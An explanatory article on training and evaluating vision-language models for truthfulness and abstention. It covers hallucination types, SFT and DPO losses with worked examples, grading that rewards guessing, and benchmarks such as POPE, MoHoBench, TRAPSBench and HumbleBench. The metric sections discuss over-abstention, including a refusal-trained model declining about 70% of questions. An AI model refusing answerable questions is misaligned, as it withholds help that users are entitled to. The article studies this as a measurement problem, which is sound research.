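# Training vision-language models to be truthful and to abstain

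## What do truthfulness and abstention mean for a vision-language model?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and replies in text. People give it photographs, scanned documents, charts and screenshots, and ask it to describe them or answer questions about them. Its replies are fluent, but some are false. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a statement that neither the image nor the facts support. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, sort hallucinations about objects into three types: naming an object that is not there, giving a real object the wrong colour or number, and misstating how two objects relate. Training can reduce such errors by making the model right more often and by teaching it to abstain, which means declining to answer because it lacks the evidence or the knowledge.

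*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a photograph of people loading luggage into a black sport utility vehicle in an underground garage to explain its model, LLaVA. A recent primer, *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), still presents LLaVA as a minimal template. Suppose a user uploads the photograph and asks, "Which company made the car?"

### From photograph to answer

Most vision-language models have three parts. Guo, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models*, describe the first, the image encoder, as a network that cuts the picture into patches, adds information about where each patch sits, and turns the patches into vectors (lists of numbers). A connector then converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In LLaVA the connector is a single matrix:

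$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

$Z_v$ is the encoder's output, $W$ is the matrix that training adjusts, and $H_v$ is the resulting set of vectors, which have the same length as word vectors. The third part, the language model, receives these image vectors in one sequence with the words of the question. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), image vectors in the Qwen2.5-VL models enter the sequence in the same way as the vector of any other token (a word or a piece of one). The language model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

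*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) still describes the same three parts, with a small two-layer network as the connector. The connector merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, and extra links carry features from three depths of the encoder into the first layers of the language model. A few models have no separate vision encoder. Bai and colleagues describe Fuyu-8B as projecting raw image patches directly into the language model.

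In the question about the car, the maker's badge may fill only a patch or two. If the encoder or the connector blurs it, the language model still gets a sequence of the usual form, with no error message, and some next token always has the highest probability. That token may be "Toyota" merely because the name often follows such words in text.

### Three reasons for a wrong answer

Suppose the model wrongly replies "It is a Toyota". One possible reason is that the photograph doesn't show who made the car, because a suitcase hides the badge and several makers sell cars of that shape. The question is then unanswerable, the term *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) uses when the visual evidence is absent or insufficient. A better model could not answer it either, and the truthful reply is that the photograph doesn't show the make. If the user had asked about "the red van", the question would have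 rested on a false premise, an assumption that the image contradicts, and a truthful reply would correct it.

The model may also misperceive the badge even though it is in plain view. If the model can sometimes read the badge correctly, it should give the right name; otherwise, it should say that there is a badge but that it cannot read it.

The model can also perceive the emblem's shape correctly but never have learned which company it belongs to. It can then truthfully describe the emblem and decline to name the company. Guo and colleagues point out a related problem, that what the language model learned from text may be wrong or may conflict with the image.

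These replies are not interchangeable. "The photograph does not show the maker" is false if the badge is legible, so a model that gives the wrong reason for abstaining still makes a false statement. A bare "I don't know" is always safe, but it doesn't tell the user whether to take another picture or ask someone else.

In *Drawing the Line*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) draw an extrinsic boundary around what the image contains and an intrinsic boundary around what a particular model can perceive and knows. They want the model to refuse questions that fall outside either. Grouping perception with knowledge makes sense if the only decision is whether to answer, but it helps less in deciding how to fix a model, since a better image encoder will not teach it the emblems of car makers. The extrinsic boundary is also hard to draw precisely. A car enthusiast might name the maker from the headlights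 alone, in which case the photograph did contain the answer and the model lacked the knowledge to recognize it. The distinction is still worth keeping. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) separates the reliability of a model's prediction from whether the available evidence supports any valid answer, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

### Truthfulness, honesty and abstention

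A model is truthful to the extent that it makes few false statements, which it can achieve by answering correctly or by abstaining. Evaluators have to decide which replies count as abstaining. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test that uses physics questions about videos, treats a reply as an answer if it expresses doubt but still commits to a claim. Under that rule, "I'm not certain, but it looks like a Toyota" is a wrong answer if the car is a Ford.

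Honesty is harder to define. In people it means saying what one believes, and the nearest counterpart in a model is a reply that agrees with what the model's internal activity indicates about the evidence. If that activity strongly indicates a Toyota, the reply "Toyota" is honest even when the car is a Ford. Answering "Ford" for the same car would be true by luck but not honest if the model's internal activity indicated that the badge was unreadable. *TRAPSBench* claims that vision-language models encode restraint about what the evidence allows but fail to express it, which would be a failure of honesty more than of perception.

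Truthfulness alone is easy to achieve. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. But that model is useless to someone who only wants to know the colour of a car in a photograph. Abstaining from a question that the model could have answered correctly is over-abstention, and every method that teaches a model to abstain risks it. Wang and colleagues score a correct answer as +1, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −1, so a model that always refuses gets the same score as one that always answers and is right half the time. Whether a user would rank the two equally surely depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

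### The training stages and their losses

Training sets the probabilities from which the model generates its reply. The encoder and the language model have usually been trained separately, each on its own kind of data, before they are joined. Pre-training the combined model then ties images to words. In 2023, Liu and colleagues trained only the connector at this stage, on about 595,000 images with captions. The next stage, instruction tuning, is supervised training on pairs of an instruction and a good response. They used 158,000 examples for this and updated the connector and the language model, but not the encoder. More recently, the Qwen team used about 67 billion tokens to train the connector of Qwen3-VL and a little over two trillion to train all three parts together, before instruction tuning on roughly 1.2 million examples.

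Instruction tuning minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from its examples. In the form that *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives for images, with slightly simpler symbols, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(v,x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $v$ is the image, $x$ is the instruction, and $y$ is the demonstrated response, which has $T$ tokens. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and the tokens before it are $y_{<t}$. The model has adjustable parameters $\theta$ and assigns probabilities $p_\theta$. The examples form the set $D$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set. If the demonstration contains "Toyota", that token adds 1.61 to the loss when the model gives it a probability of 0.2, but only 0.11 when the probability is 0.9.

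No term in this formula depends on whether the demonstration is true, or on whether this particular model could have read the badge. The model therefore fits its data, errors included, as Guo and colleagues point out. Lowering the loss also teaches the model to produce car makers' names without seeing the evidence for them, if people who could read the badge wrote the demonstrations and the model cannot read it.

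Imitation also doesn't show the model worse responses to avoid, but preference training does. The older form of preference training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses, a reward scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward may come from a second model trained on human judgements or from an automatic check against a known answer. A penalty usually keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point.

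Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same objective without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, works on preference pairs, each of which holds two responses to one prompt with a mark on the better one. For any response $y$ to a prompt $x$, write $h_\theta(y)$ for how far training has shifted its probability from the starting point:

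$$h_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The loss compares this shift for the two responses in a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big)\big)\Big]$$

For a vision-language model, the prompt $x$ now contains both the image and the question. The better response is $y_w$ and the worse one is $y_l$. The model being trained assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to a whole response, and the reference model, normally a fixed copy from before preference training, assigns it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. $D$ is now the set of preference pairs. $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

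In the garage photograph with the badge hidden, the better response is "The photo does not show who made it" and the worse is "It is a Toyota". Suppose the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.20, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start of training, the trained model is identical to the reference model, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. After some training steps, the trained model's probability has risen to 0.06 for the abstention and fallen to 0.10 for the guess. The fractions are now 3 and 0.5, and their logarithms are 1.10 and −0.69. The difference is 1.79, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.179. Since $\sigma(0.179)$ is about 0.545, the loss is 0.608.

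The loss has fallen, but the model is still more likely to name Toyota than to abstain, because DPO rewards change relative to the reference model, which strongly favored guessing. The loss would be exactly the same if the probability of abstention had dropped from 0.02 to 0.01 while that of the guess dropped from 0.20 to about 0.017. The freed probability would then go to other responses, possibly including "It is a Honda". With $\beta$ at 1, the original shift would already reduce the loss to 0.154, leaving little pressure to shift further. Rafailov and colleagues also show that the update gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order relative to the reference. In their experiments, a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

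### Why ordinary training favours guessing

Some of the guessing starts in pre-training. Kalai and colleagues analyse language models in general, with examples from text, and show that a model that reproduces the statistics of its data well will still make errors on arbitrary facts, which have no pattern to learn. Their lower bound on the error rate depends on how many facts appear only once in the data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Emblems of obscure car makers are plausibly facts of the same sort. Kalai and colleagues still think hallucination is avoidable, because a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

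Instruction tuning could teach that reply, but only if the demonstrations contain it. Liu and colleagues had a text-only version of GPT-4 write their questions and answers from captions and object positions. For the conversations, they told it not to ask any question "that cannot be answered confidently", so it should never have asked about the SUV's maker, which the captions do not mention. However, in one worked example in their instructions, the question is whether a skier is doing cross-country or downhill skiing, and the answer is that the photograph cannot settle it but cross-country is more likely. Under the rule in *TRAPSBench*, that would probably count as an answer.

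The gap extends beyond one dataset. Bai and colleagues report that instruction data contains few refusals and few instructions that do not match the image, and that models tend to reply "Yes" even when the right answer is "No". The Qwen team discarded queries that were "not readily verifiable" when assembling the examples for Qwen3-VL. They filtered for verifiability rather than answerability, but the filter seems likely to have removed questions without a determinate answer too.

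Grading also encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". If "Toyota" has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way. Subtracting a point for a wrong answer would make abstaining the better choice in this example, since the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average.

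The proof concerns the best strategy for a test-taker, and it applies to the behaviour of trained models only if test scores influence training. That seems likely, because developers compare versions of a model by their benchmark results, and a reinforcement learning reward that checks only for the right answer applies the same scoring rule during training. But the size of the effect in vision-language models has to be measured, and the ten benchmarks do not test how well a model recognises the limits of an image.

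Preference training can have the opposite effect, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it has reduced some hallucinations, including common misconceptions. Much depends on who chooses the preferred response in each pair. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. But Bai and colleagues cite the LSMDC challenge, a contest in describing film clips, where human judges valued correctness more than specificity. An annotator who cannot check who made the car, however, can judge the reply by little except its tone. If that annotator prefers "It is a Toyota", the preferred and rejected responses in the worked example swap, and the same formula trains the model to guess.

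## How are truthfulness and abstention measured?

Early measures of hallucination automatically check whether a description mentions something that is not in the photograph, such as a dog. A human annotator can make the same check even without knowing enough to identify the maker of a car in the picture. Later measures also record whether a model abstains, but they give abstentions different weight, so the same model can look careful on one measure and useless on another.

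### Counting false statements

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) compares the objects that a caption mentions with the objects in the image. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) lists a per-instance and a per-sentence score. The per-instance score is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and the per-sentence score is the share of sentences that mention at least one such object. Lower scores are better. For example, a model might describe the garage photograph in two sentences, which mention a car, a suitcase, a man and a dog. If only the dog is not in the photograph, and only one sentence mentions it, the per-instance score is 25% and the per-sentence score is 50%.

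To compute CHAIR, a program has to recognise that "SUV", "car" and "vehicle" can refer to the same thing. *A Survey on Benchmarks of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) says CHAIR is unstable and needs complex hand-written parsing rules. CHAIR also does not penalise wrong colours, wrong numbers or anything the caption leaves out. The caption "An indoor scene" gets a perfect score because it mentions no objects. A training method can therefore lower CHAIR just by making descriptions shorter, so the score means little without a measure of how much the descriptions cover. Object HalBench applies the same kind of count to longer descriptions from vision-language models and has the same weakness.

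POPE avoids parsing by using yes/no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" *When Images Speak Louder* (2025) reports POPE precision and recall as well as accuracy, which helps show whether a model errs toward "Yes" or "No". If half the questions concern absent objects, always answering "Yes" and always answering "No" both give 50% accuracy, but recall is 100% for "Yes" and 0% for "No". POPE tests only whether objects exist, and its yes/no questions cannot show what a model would have invented unprompted. It also leaves little room for improvement. InternVL-2.5 scored 89.0 overall without any correction, and two older methods for reducing hallucination lowered that score.

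AMBER uses both free descriptions and fixed questions, and it covers objects' existence, attributes and relations. It doesn't use a language model as a judge, so two laboratories scoring the same replies should get the same result. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) objects that tests of this kind sort errors into broad classes without showing which visual ability failed. For example, misjudging a car's colour and misjudging its shape are both attribute errors, but they may need different remedies.

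MMHal-Bench consists of open questions, and a language model grades the replies. It can therefore catch errors that a check against a list of visible objects would miss, such as an invented car maker. However, its scores depend on the grader. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* that tests with such judges are harder to reproduce and may inherit the judge's bias.

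CHAIR's object counts and POPE's yes/no questions both handle abstention poorly. POPE's format doesn't allow the answer "I can't tell", while a model that gave that answer instead of describing the image would get a perfect CHAIR score.

### What an abstention is worth

Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Recall is not enough on its own, because a model that always abstains scores 100%. It is usually paired with the false-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains.

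The false-abstention rate measures over-abstention only approximately. Suppose a model abstains from 10 of 100 answerable questions and would have got four of those ten wrong. Its false-abstention rate is 10%, but only six of the abstentions withheld a correct answer, and the other four prevented false statements. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to find out what the model would have answered, for instance by giving the same questions to the version from before abstention training.

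Researchers on text-only models sorted the test questions in advance by the model's knowledge boundary, the line between questions that a particular model answers reliably and those that it does not. A model earned a point for correctly answering a question within its boundary or for refusing one outside it. Wang and colleagues object that the boundary is hard to locate and differs between models, so two models would in effect be scored on different tests.

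Their alternative, the trust score, needs no such line. It averages the +1, 0 or −1 that each reply earns, so it equals the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. If $\text{Acc}$ is the share of correct answers and $\text{RefR}$ is the refusal rate, the share of wrong answers is $1-\text{Acc}-\text{RefR}$, which gives

$$s_{\text{trust}} = \text{Acc} - (1-\text{Acc}-\text{RefR}) = 2\cdot\text{Acc} + \text{RefR} - 1$$

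A model that answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong has a trust score of 0.20, or 20 in the percentage form that Wang and colleagues use. A model that gets 50 right, abstains on 30 and gets 20 wrong scores 30. A model that always abstains scores 0.

The more cautious model gave ten fewer correct answers and twenty fewer false ones. The trust score counts that as a gain because it adds one point for a correct answer and subtracts one for a false answer. If a false answer instead subtracts $\lambda$ points, the two models score $60-40\lambda$ and $50-20\lambda$, which are equal when $\lambda$ is 0.5. When $\lambda$ is lower than that, the model that always answers scores higher. When $\lambda$ is 3, the scores are −60 and −10, and a user would be better off with a model that never answers, which scores 0. For a single question, answering raises the expected score only when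 the probability of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This threshold is one half under the trust score and three quarters when $\lambda$ is 3.

Scores below zero occur in practice. On MMMU, a test that requires specialist knowledge, LLaVA-1.5-7B never refused, answered 34.70% of the questions correctly and scored −30.60. After one form of refusal training, it scored 0.11, about the same as a model that always says "I don't know". Its accuracy fell to 15.22% because it refused 69.67% of the questions.

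The trust score also doesn't measure whether the model abstained from the right questions. For example, two models could take a test with 70 answerable and 30 unanswerable questions. Model A abstains from all 30 unanswerable questions and gets 50 of the others right and 20 wrong. Model B gets 50 answerable questions right, abstains from the other 20 and from 10 unanswerable ones, and invents answers to the remaining 20 unanswerable ones. Both have 50 correct answers, 30 abstentions and 20 false answers, so both score 30. The highest possible score on this test is 70, because even a correct abstention scores zero.

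*TRAPSBench* introduces a score that separates the two. The Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score, PECS, is

$$\text{PECS} = \text{Acc} \times \max(0,\ \text{AbsRec} - \text{FalseAbs})$$

Here $\text{Acc}$ is accuracy on the answerable questions only, $\text{AbsRec}$ is abstention recall and $\text{FalseAbs}$ is the false-abstention rate. Both models answer 50 of the 70 answerable questions correctly, an accuracy of 0.71. Model A has an abstention recall of 1 and no false abstentions, so its PECS is 0.71. Model B has an abstention recall of 0.33 and a false-abstention rate of 0.29, so its PECS is about 0.03. A model that always abstains or never abstains scores 0.

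Many papers instead report abstention F1, the harmonic mean of abstention recall and the share of abstentions that were justified. This penalises needless abstention, but a model that abstains on exactly the right questions and answers all the others wrongly still gets a perfect F1. PECS is a product, so its value alone cannot distinguish a knowledgeable model that rarely abstains from a less knowledgeable one that abstains well. The three components are more informative than any of the combined scores.

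### MoHoBench, where no question has an answer

A benchmark also needs unanswerable questions. For *MoHoBench*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025) had four vision-language models write questions about everyday photographs and some unusual or synthetic images. The final version has 12,158 questions of four types, covering 2,334 images. The examples below all concern one photograph of elephants near water.

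| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context dependent | 3,122 | Why are the elephants gathering near the water? |
| False premise | 2,623 | How do they keep warm in the snowy tundra? |
| Subjective or philosophical | 3,983 | Does the photograph evoke the interconnectedness of living beings? |
| Vague description | 2,430 | What colour is the thing behind them? |

A language model, o3-mini, classifies each reply as a refusal or not, counting indirect refusals such as calling the question complex without giving a definite answer. GPT-4o then rates the explanation given with each refusal and the helpfulness of every reply. On a sample covering 105 images, people agreed with this automatic evaluation 91.43% of the time, close to the 95.24% agreement between human annotators that Zhu and colleagues report.

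The 28 models tested had an average refusal rate of 21.3%, ranging from 7.4% for QVQ-72B-Preview to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B-Vision-Instruct, which is similar in size. Model size correlated only weakly with refusal rate (0.46 among models not made by OpenAI). The Llama model also had the lowest ratings for explanations and helpfulness, so its frequent refusals did not mean that it could identify what was wrong with the question.

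Every question in MoHoBench is unanswerable, so a program that always prints "I can't answer that" would score 100%. Zhu and colleagues later trained models to refuse at rates near 100%, but those rates can't be interpreted without a separate test on answerable questions.

The way the questions were selected also lowers the refusal rates. Zhu and colleagues ran five strong models on the candidate questions and kept a question only if at least three of them tried to answer it. At most two of the five models could have refused each kept question, so their average refusal rate on those questions could not exceed 40% in that round. The same five models are among the 28 in the results. The 21.3% figure therefore describes questions chosen because strong models fail to refuse them, and the rate on unanswerable questions from ordinary users could be much higher.

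Some of these questions may also not call for a refusal. Subjective questions make up a third of the benchmark, and most models refuse fewer than 5% of them. But saying that a photograph of elephants evokes the interconnectedness of life expresses an opinion, and it is hard to see what false statement a refusal would have prevented. For the vague questions, the most useful reply may be to ask which thing the user means.

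### Pairs of questions and hidden shortcuts

Pairing each unanswerable question with a similar answerable one keeps a model from scoring well by refusing every question. *TRAPSBench* does this with 1,404 pairs of videos from a physics simulator. One video in each pair shows the outcome, while in the other a wall hides it or the video stops before a chaotic process, such as tumbling dice, has settled. The simulator supplies the correct answer, and three language models judge each written reply by majority vote without seeing the video.

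None of the sixteen models did well when the prompt did not mention abstaining. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest PECS, 0.292, with an accuracy of 63.4% and an abstention recall of 49.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, was more accurate at 72% but had an abstention recall of only 30% and a PECS of 0.199. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 70%, an abstention recall of 10% and a PECS of 0.064. The Gemini and GPT-5 models had false-abstention rates of 1.5% or less, so over-abstention was hardly a problem for them here, though it may become one after training.

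The researchers also worded some questions to make them impossible to answer, such as by asking about a ball of a colour that does not exist. Models detected these about four times as readily as they detected missing visual evidence. Abstention recall therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions, and the same model can have very different recall on two benchmarks even if both measure it correctly.

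*CertainlyUncertain* covers a broader range of subjects than physics simulations, with 178,000 questions in contrastive pairs. Some of the unanswerable questions come from digitally painting over part of an image, so that a question about it can no longer be answered. The dataset comes with a metric called confidence-weighted accuracy. *TRAPSBench* points out that editing images can leave artefacts, and that the metric can't be used on models available only through a text interface, because it needs access to their token scores.

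Such artefacts matter because a model could abstain whenever an image looks edited, whatever the question. *From Knowing to Abstaining* reports an audit for such shortcuts. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct each question with its answer options but without the image, and recorded the model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt. They trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict from this vector whether the question was answerable. They trained another probe on vectors from the image without the question. On a balanced benchmark with no shortcuts, each probe should be right about half the time on examples it wasn't trained on.

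On the MM-UPD benchmark, the probe without images was right 90.17% of the time. On TUBench, the probe without questions averaged 60.88% but reached 99.67% on one subclass. TUBench created unanswerable questions about tables by blanking out cells, and a blank cell is easy to spot. A third benchmark, UNK-VQA, was much less predictable from one input alone, with probe accuracy of 54.04% without images and 52.59% without questions.

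These results do not show that the models tested on MM-UPD or TUBench used the shortcuts. The probes learned from labelled examples which cues go with unanswerable questions, and a model that was not trained on the benchmark has no such labels. The risk of shortcuts is much greater when researchers train a model on one part of a benchmark and test it on another. The model can then learn the cues as the probes did, and its abstention recall may rise even if it uses the image no better than before.

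*From Knowing to Abstaining* offers a replacement, VAD-R, which uses unedited photographs. A model wrote the questions, and the researchers ranked them with a text-only probe and discarded those whose answerability the probe could predict. That left 4,066 supposedly unanswerable questions. A second model checked these against the images and accepted only 926, which the researchers paired with 926 answerable ones. The low acceptance rate isn't surprising, since removing questions with predictable labels probably leaves a higher share with wrong labels. People who checked 100 of the test examples found 93% of the annotations correct.

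Probes of both kinds were right slightly less than half the time on VAD-R. This result was nearly guaranteed for the text probe because the filter used the same base model, and a different model might still find usable cues. When asked the questions directly, eight open models abstained on only 11.4% of the unanswerable ones on average, and three closed models on 16.3%. Recall is far higher when the prompt asks outright whether the question is answerable. The open models chose correctly between answering and abstaining in 55.7% of all cases, while always answering would give 50%.

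Conversely, when a benchmark wrongly labels a question as answerable, it counts a correct abstention as a false one. In *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026) audited benchmarks whose questions require an external knowledge base as well as an image. They found recurring cases in which the knowledge base does not support the annotated answer or the question is too loosely worded to have an answer.

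### Abstaining when the retrieved evidence is poor

Models increasingly work with outside sources. When a user asks about the car in the garage, for example, a system might search for pages that match the badge. The search may return an article on the right company, an article on another company with a similar emblem, or nothing relevant. Researchers in this area call declining to answer in the last two cases "deflection".

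*Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Moratelli, Davis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,775 samples. Older tests become less useful as training sets grow, because a model that has memorised the answer no longer needs the retrieved text. The new benchmark therefore filters for questions that still depend on retrieval, and the filtering can be repeated as models change. Its four scenarios separate what a model remembers from how it handles incomplete or conflicting evidence. The 20 models tested usually failed to deflect (decline to answer) when the evidence was noisy or misleading.

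Metrics differ in how much credit they give for deflecting. *BERAG* (2026) uses a rule called Strict RAG, which accepts only the right answer if the search has found the document that contains it, and only a deflection if the search has missed that document. If the search finds the right document for 40% of the questions, a system that always deflects scores 60% under this rule but 0 under the trust score.

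Always deflecting is also a baseline for the accuracy of the deflection decisions alone. The better of two systems in *BERAG* decided correctly in 93.2% of cases when it retrieved one document per question and in 83.3% when it retrieved five. But a single retrieved document is often the wrong one, so always deflecting would also have scored well with one document. Under strict RAG, an answer from memory also counts as wrong when the right document is missing, even if the answer is true. That makes sense for a system that must cite its evidence, but it measures whether the system sticks to the evidence more than whether its answers are true.

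### Rejecting every option

HumbleBench, the benchmark by Tong and colleagues, again uses questions about the image alone and makes abstention easy to score. Each of its 22,831 questions has four specific options and "None of the above", which is the correct answer to 14.57% of them. GPT-4-Turbo drafted 41,843 questions from detailed image annotations, and four members of the research team checked every draft and deleted 45.44% of them.

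The revised paper covers 27 models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The table shows how often six of them were right when a specific option was correct, how often they chose "None of the above" when it was correct (the hit rate), and how often they chose it when it was not (the false-alarm rate).

| Model | Accuracy on specific options | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
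| Gemini-3-Flash | 81.59% | 51.78% | 4.65% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 78.63% | 47.38% | 5.97% |
| GPT-5 | 78.42% | 38.41% | 3.12% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 78.72% | 37.84% | 3.24% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 82.99% | 34.59% | 1.57% |
| Cambrian-8B | 53.90% | 65.32% | 28.64% |

Qwen3-VL-235B was the best of all 27 at picking a correct specific option, yet it missed about two thirds of the cases in which every specific option was false. The small open model Cambrian-8B has the highest hit rate, but it also chooses "None of the above" in more than a quarter of the cases where it shouldn't. A measure from signal detection theory, $d'$, separates the ability to tell the two kinds of question apart from a mere readiness to choose that option:

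$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction $p$ of the area to its left. The rates in the table give a $d'$ of about 0.96 for Cambrian-8B and 1.72 for Gemini-3-Flash, so Cambrian-8B is much worse at distinguishing the cases despite its higher hit rate.

Tong and colleagues used this measure to test the effect of prompting models to choose "None of the above" when the visual evidence is insufficient. Across 20 open models, the average hit rate rose from 25.74% to 37.43%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 5.23% to 11.15%. Their main metric, the average of the hit rate and of one minus the false-alarm rate, improved from 60.25% to 63.14%, but the average $d'$ fell from 1.15 to 1.02. The models rejected the options more often but did not get better at distinguishing when to do so. Abstention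 training could produce the same pattern, and a higher refusal rate or abstention recall alone could not rule it out.

Choosing "None of the above" also differs from abstaining because it asserts that four statements are false, which a viewer can verify in most of these questions. The option is always listed, whereas a user who asks about a hidden badge doesn't remind the model that the photograph may not show it. Tong and colleagues also replaced the images with random noise to remove the evidence altogether. The open models still chose a specific option for nearly half of the questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "None of the above" 90.52% of the time, but VILA1.5-8B did so only 12.74% of the time.

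For comparison, five people each answered 100 questions. Their hit rate on unmodified questions was 67.5%, while no model exceeded 52.5% on the same questions, although the strongest models were better at picking correct specific options. The gap is little more than one question per person, because each person saw only eight unmodified questions for which "None of the above" was correct. A larger set of altered questions gives firmer evidence. Every specific option in these was false, and people rejected them all 62% of the time, while the open models averaged 24.26% on nearly identical versions. One open model, GLM-4.1V-Thinking, reached 60.8% with only nine billion parameters.

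## Does instruction training on many tasks make answers more truthful?

GPT-4 wrote the instruction data for the original LLaVA. Researchers soon also began using the many datasets that people had already labelled for computer vision, with tasks ranging from reading scanned documents to identifying plants. Models trained on this mix of tasks often do better on POPE's yes/no questions about objects, but it is much less clear that they make fewer false statements when they describe an image. The usual training also includes nothing designed to teach abstention.

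### How researchers turn datasets into instructions

A dataset for image classification might pair a photograph of a car with the label "Toyota". Researchers turn the pair into a training example by adding an instruction, such as "Name the maker of this vehicle", and using the label as the target response. They usually write the instruction as a template, and a program fills the gaps with each example's question, answer options or image region.

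One dataset can supply several tasks. If it pairs regions of an image with captions, a model can learn to write a caption for a region, pick the right caption from a list, or find the region that a caption describes. In *MultiInstruct*, Xu, Shen and Huang (2022) derived 28 of their 62 tasks from existing tasks in this way.

Datasets differ greatly in size, so researchers also have to choose how often to draw from each. Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *InstructBLIP*, drew from dataset $d$ with probability

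$$p_d = \frac{\sqrt{S_d}}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}\sqrt{S_i}}$$

where $S_d$ is the number of examples in that dataset and $D$ is the number of datasets. Suppose one dataset has 10,000 examples and another has a million. Drawing in proportion to size takes only 1% of the examples from the smaller one. Drawing equally from both takes 50%, so the model sees the same few examples again and again. The square-root rule takes 9%. Even so, Dai and colleagues adjusted some of the weights by hand.

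Researchers hold some tasks out of training to check whether a model has learned to follow instructions in general. Dai and colleagues trained on 13 datasets and tested on 13 others, including four kinds of task the model had never seen, such as answering questions about videos. These tests measure accuracy, and a model can improve on a new task but still invent objects when it describes a photograph.

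### Four early training sets

MultiInstruct, InstructBLIP, Vision-Flan and LLaVA-1.5 date from 2022 to 2024 and are now outdated. They are still worth knowing for their ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time.

MultiInstruct draws on 21 datasets and has five expert-written instructions for each task. Training on it improved an older model, OFA, on all nine held-out tasks. On visual entailment, which asks whether an image supports a sentence, OFA's average accuracy rose from 41.86% to 55.06%. A second version trained on the same tasks with only each task's name instead of instructions. It got nothing right when the answer had to be a region of the image, while the version trained with full instructions averaged 47.22%. Using five wordings per task instead of one raised the overall score from 42.81 to 47.82. Xu and colleagues did not measure hallucination.

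InstructBLIP started from BLIP-2 and trained only the connector. Each task had 10 to 15 instruction templates, some with words such as "briefly" so that the model wouldn't learn to give short answers to everything. In the main ablation, Dai and colleagues trained on the same datasets without the instructions. This model did about as well on those datasets but no better than BLIP-2 on the held-out ones. Removing the balanced sampling hurt performance less, lowering one version's average on four training datasets from 94.1 to 92.6.

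*Vision-Flan* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is much more varied, with 187 tasks and about 1.66 million examples. Seven computer science graduate students prepared the datasets and wrote instructions, and the team solved 20 examples of each newly devised task by hand to check that it made sense. The team first trained a model on all 187 tasks, after which it gave very short replies. They then trained it on just 1,000 of LLaVA's GPT-4-written examples, which raised its score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of conversational replies, from 38.5 to 78.3.

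LLaVA-1.5 has the simplest recipe. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) combined 665,000 examples from ten sources and sampled each with equal probability. They kept the original 158,000 examples written by GPT-4 and added 40,000 text-only conversations. Most of the rest came from academic datasets. They added the sentence "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." to questions with short answers.

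Liu and colleagues' ablation added changes one at a time and tracked the score on MME, which tests perception with yes/no questions. Adding VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, raised the score from 809.6 to 1197.0. Adding the sentence about the answer format then raised it to 1323.8, with no new images or facts. They did not run the same steps on a hallucination test, so the ablation can't show which change made the model more truthful.

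### What happened to POPE scores

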